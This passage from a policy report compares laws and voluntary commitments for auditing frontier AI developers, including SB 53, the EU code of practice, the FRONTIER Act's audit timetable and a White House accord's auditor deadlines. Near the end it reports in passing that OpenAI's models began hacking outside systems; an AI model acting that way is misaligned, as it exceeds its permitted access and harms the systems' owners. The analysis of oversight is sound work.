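SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state. They must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a new model, but a developer that used no outsiders can comply by saying so. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. It also protects employees who report dangers, which makes it more likely that someone will expose a lie.

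According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, California's law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and gives government bodies the power to check. Ziosi and colleagues, one of whom has since joined Anthropic, think this suits a field where nobody yet knows which rules work, and hope the evidence will inform later laws. They also write that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models. For now, a developer's safety report in California is backed by a possible fine, but usually nobody outside the company has checked it.

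The effectiveness of that fine depends on how precise the developer's framework is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8, and the median was 18. Low scores are unsurprising in such a young field, but many commitments were also too vague for anyone to determine whether the company had kept them, which is a more serious problem for enforcement. A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to keep those rules vague, unless the state requires detail.

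New York's law closely follows California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. It also sets up an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. Illinois has adopted a similar approach, according to Ziosi and colleagues.

The European rules come closer to requiring an audit. The AI Act obliges developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. Developers may show that they comply by signing a code of practice. The code commits them to using independent outside evaluators unless a model is much like one already shown to be safe, or no qualified evaluator is available. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) criticises the code for asking developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access without specifying what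 that means. An evaluator might therefore get only black-box access.

The European fines are large enough to matter to the biggest companies, and they also apply to developers that give the Commission misleading information in reply to a formal request. If the Commission used its formal powers when it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents, the companies' replies are more credible than their press statements. But the public has not seen the replies. Nobody yet knows how readily the Commission will fine an AI developer either, and if companies don't expect to be fined, the threat of a fine is little reason to believe them.

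### The FRONTIER Act

Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI told the public about the Hugging Face break-in. The bill has sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A month after its introduction, another congressman was still pressing for a September committee session to amend it and wanted to add language on containing AI models, according to Kelley's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026). House committees approved eleven AI bills that summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

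The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced, has two levels of audit. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result.

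Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the framework was good enough. For these developers, an unfavourable finding would start a timetable:

1. The auditor sends its report to the developer and to an under secretary at the Department of Commerce at the same time, at least every six months.
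2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the auditor what it has done or will do about each recommended correction.
3. Within another seven days, the auditor gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the under secretary a response that includes the auditor's opinion.

Sending the report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time prevents the developer from withholding it. If the auditor later learns that the developer's response was misleading, it must report this within seven days. The under secretary can order another assessment to repeat the auditor's work or check whether the developer made the corrections.

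The bill requires the developer to publish the original report, but not the developer's reply or the auditor's opinion of that reply. It also exempts assessment material from freedom of information requests. A user might therefore read about a serious weakness, then wait up to six months for the next report to learn whether the reply satisfied the auditor. Publishing the signed opinion would be a small change that would help readers a great deal.

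The bill would fine a developer that failed to reply or misrepresented what it had done, but would not directly fine one that admitted it was not fixing the fault. If the danger were imminent, the auditor would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. For lesser faults, the developer would face pressure mainly from officials and bad publicity.

The bill would change the auditor's incentives as well. An auditor would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction. That makes false approval riskier for the auditor and gives it a reason to report problems in writing. But the bill would also protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, and developers would still choose and pay them.

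The bill's rule on false claims is in one way weaker than the Californian law's. It forbids developers to knowingly make inaccurate statements or convey a false impression, but only in the reports that accompany new or substantially changed models. A misleading account of an incident in a blog post would not break it. The bill would also bar states from enforcing new obligations on developers in risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. This would probably displace much of SB 53, so Californians could lose its broader ban on misleading statements while gaining an audit.

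Developers could redact trade secrets, so Anthropic could probably still have withheld most of what it cut from METR's November report. But they would have to describe and justify each kind of redaction. State or federal officials could also ask the under secretary to review a redaction that seemed too broad, whereas METR's readers had no such official to ask.

### The White House accord

While Congress considered the bill, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: internal controls on what models can do and how they behave, an internal team to check those controls, an outside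 auditor or evaluator to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the government's new AI task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

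The original text set no dates, but the task force and the companies agreed some on 3 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. Each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The commitment on board committees is softer, and the companies "will aim" to convene them by the end of January, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

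A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The accord doesn't say who is qualified to audit and, as Desai points out, it doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts of interest. The auditors' reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so customers can't use them unless the company also publishes them.

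The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that the auditors will presumably apply. A company could be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and Desai warns that an audit firm's objectivity is in doubt if it helped design the controls it is assessing. There may be an innocent reason for the order, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works.

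On Hawley's account, trustworthiness depends on keeping commitments, so the accord still gives outsiders something definite to judge. Before September, a developer that refused outside audits had broken no promise. Six companies have now made a public commitment with a deadline, and any that misses it will have to explain why.

### Voluntary promises and legal duties

Voluntary arrangements are quicker than legally required ones. METR's researchers started work inside Anthropic thirteen days after the company disclosed its first three incidents. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have 180 days to write the rules for licensed auditors. Once a suitable auditor had been licensed, the largest developers would have up to a year to hire one. The first licensed assessment could come more than eighteen months after the bill became law, and by then developers would have released several new generations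 of models.

Voluntary arrangements can also adapt. METR's terms with Anthropic improved within months in 2026 without a change in the law. A law written in 2026 might commit everyone to tests that soon become useless. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts don't agree on the main risks.

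The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and officials could raise that figure but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power than that, those models would fall outside the definition, and only Congress could expand it to include them.

A company can change a voluntary arrangement in its own favour as easily as in the public's. In July 2026 an outside review found that leading developers had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols (KASU, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). Anthropic cancelled METR's check of how it divided its computing power partway through the work. Goodwill is least dependable when the problem an auditor finds is expensive to fix. On the day of the White House signing, the New York Times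 reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

Speed matters most for finding problems, but legal force matters more for making sure that somebody deals with them. A law could require developers to respond publicly to findings and punish them for false answers, while letting auditors choose the tests and change them every few months. These requirements don't depend on which tests are best. The accord itself mentions that laws may follow, and even Anthropic's Amodei called it only "a start".

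Voluntary promises have some legal force. The FTC can act against American companies that deceive consumers, as it did when TRUSTe skipped the annual rechecks it had promised. A developer that advertised an independent audit it had never commissioned would risk similar action. It would risk much less by hiring a weak auditor and describing the result accurately.

All six companies have said that there will be an auditor. A company that has hired a reputable one by 31 December has little reason to hide the auditor's name, so if a company still won't name its auditor in January, its customers can reasonably take that as a bad sign.
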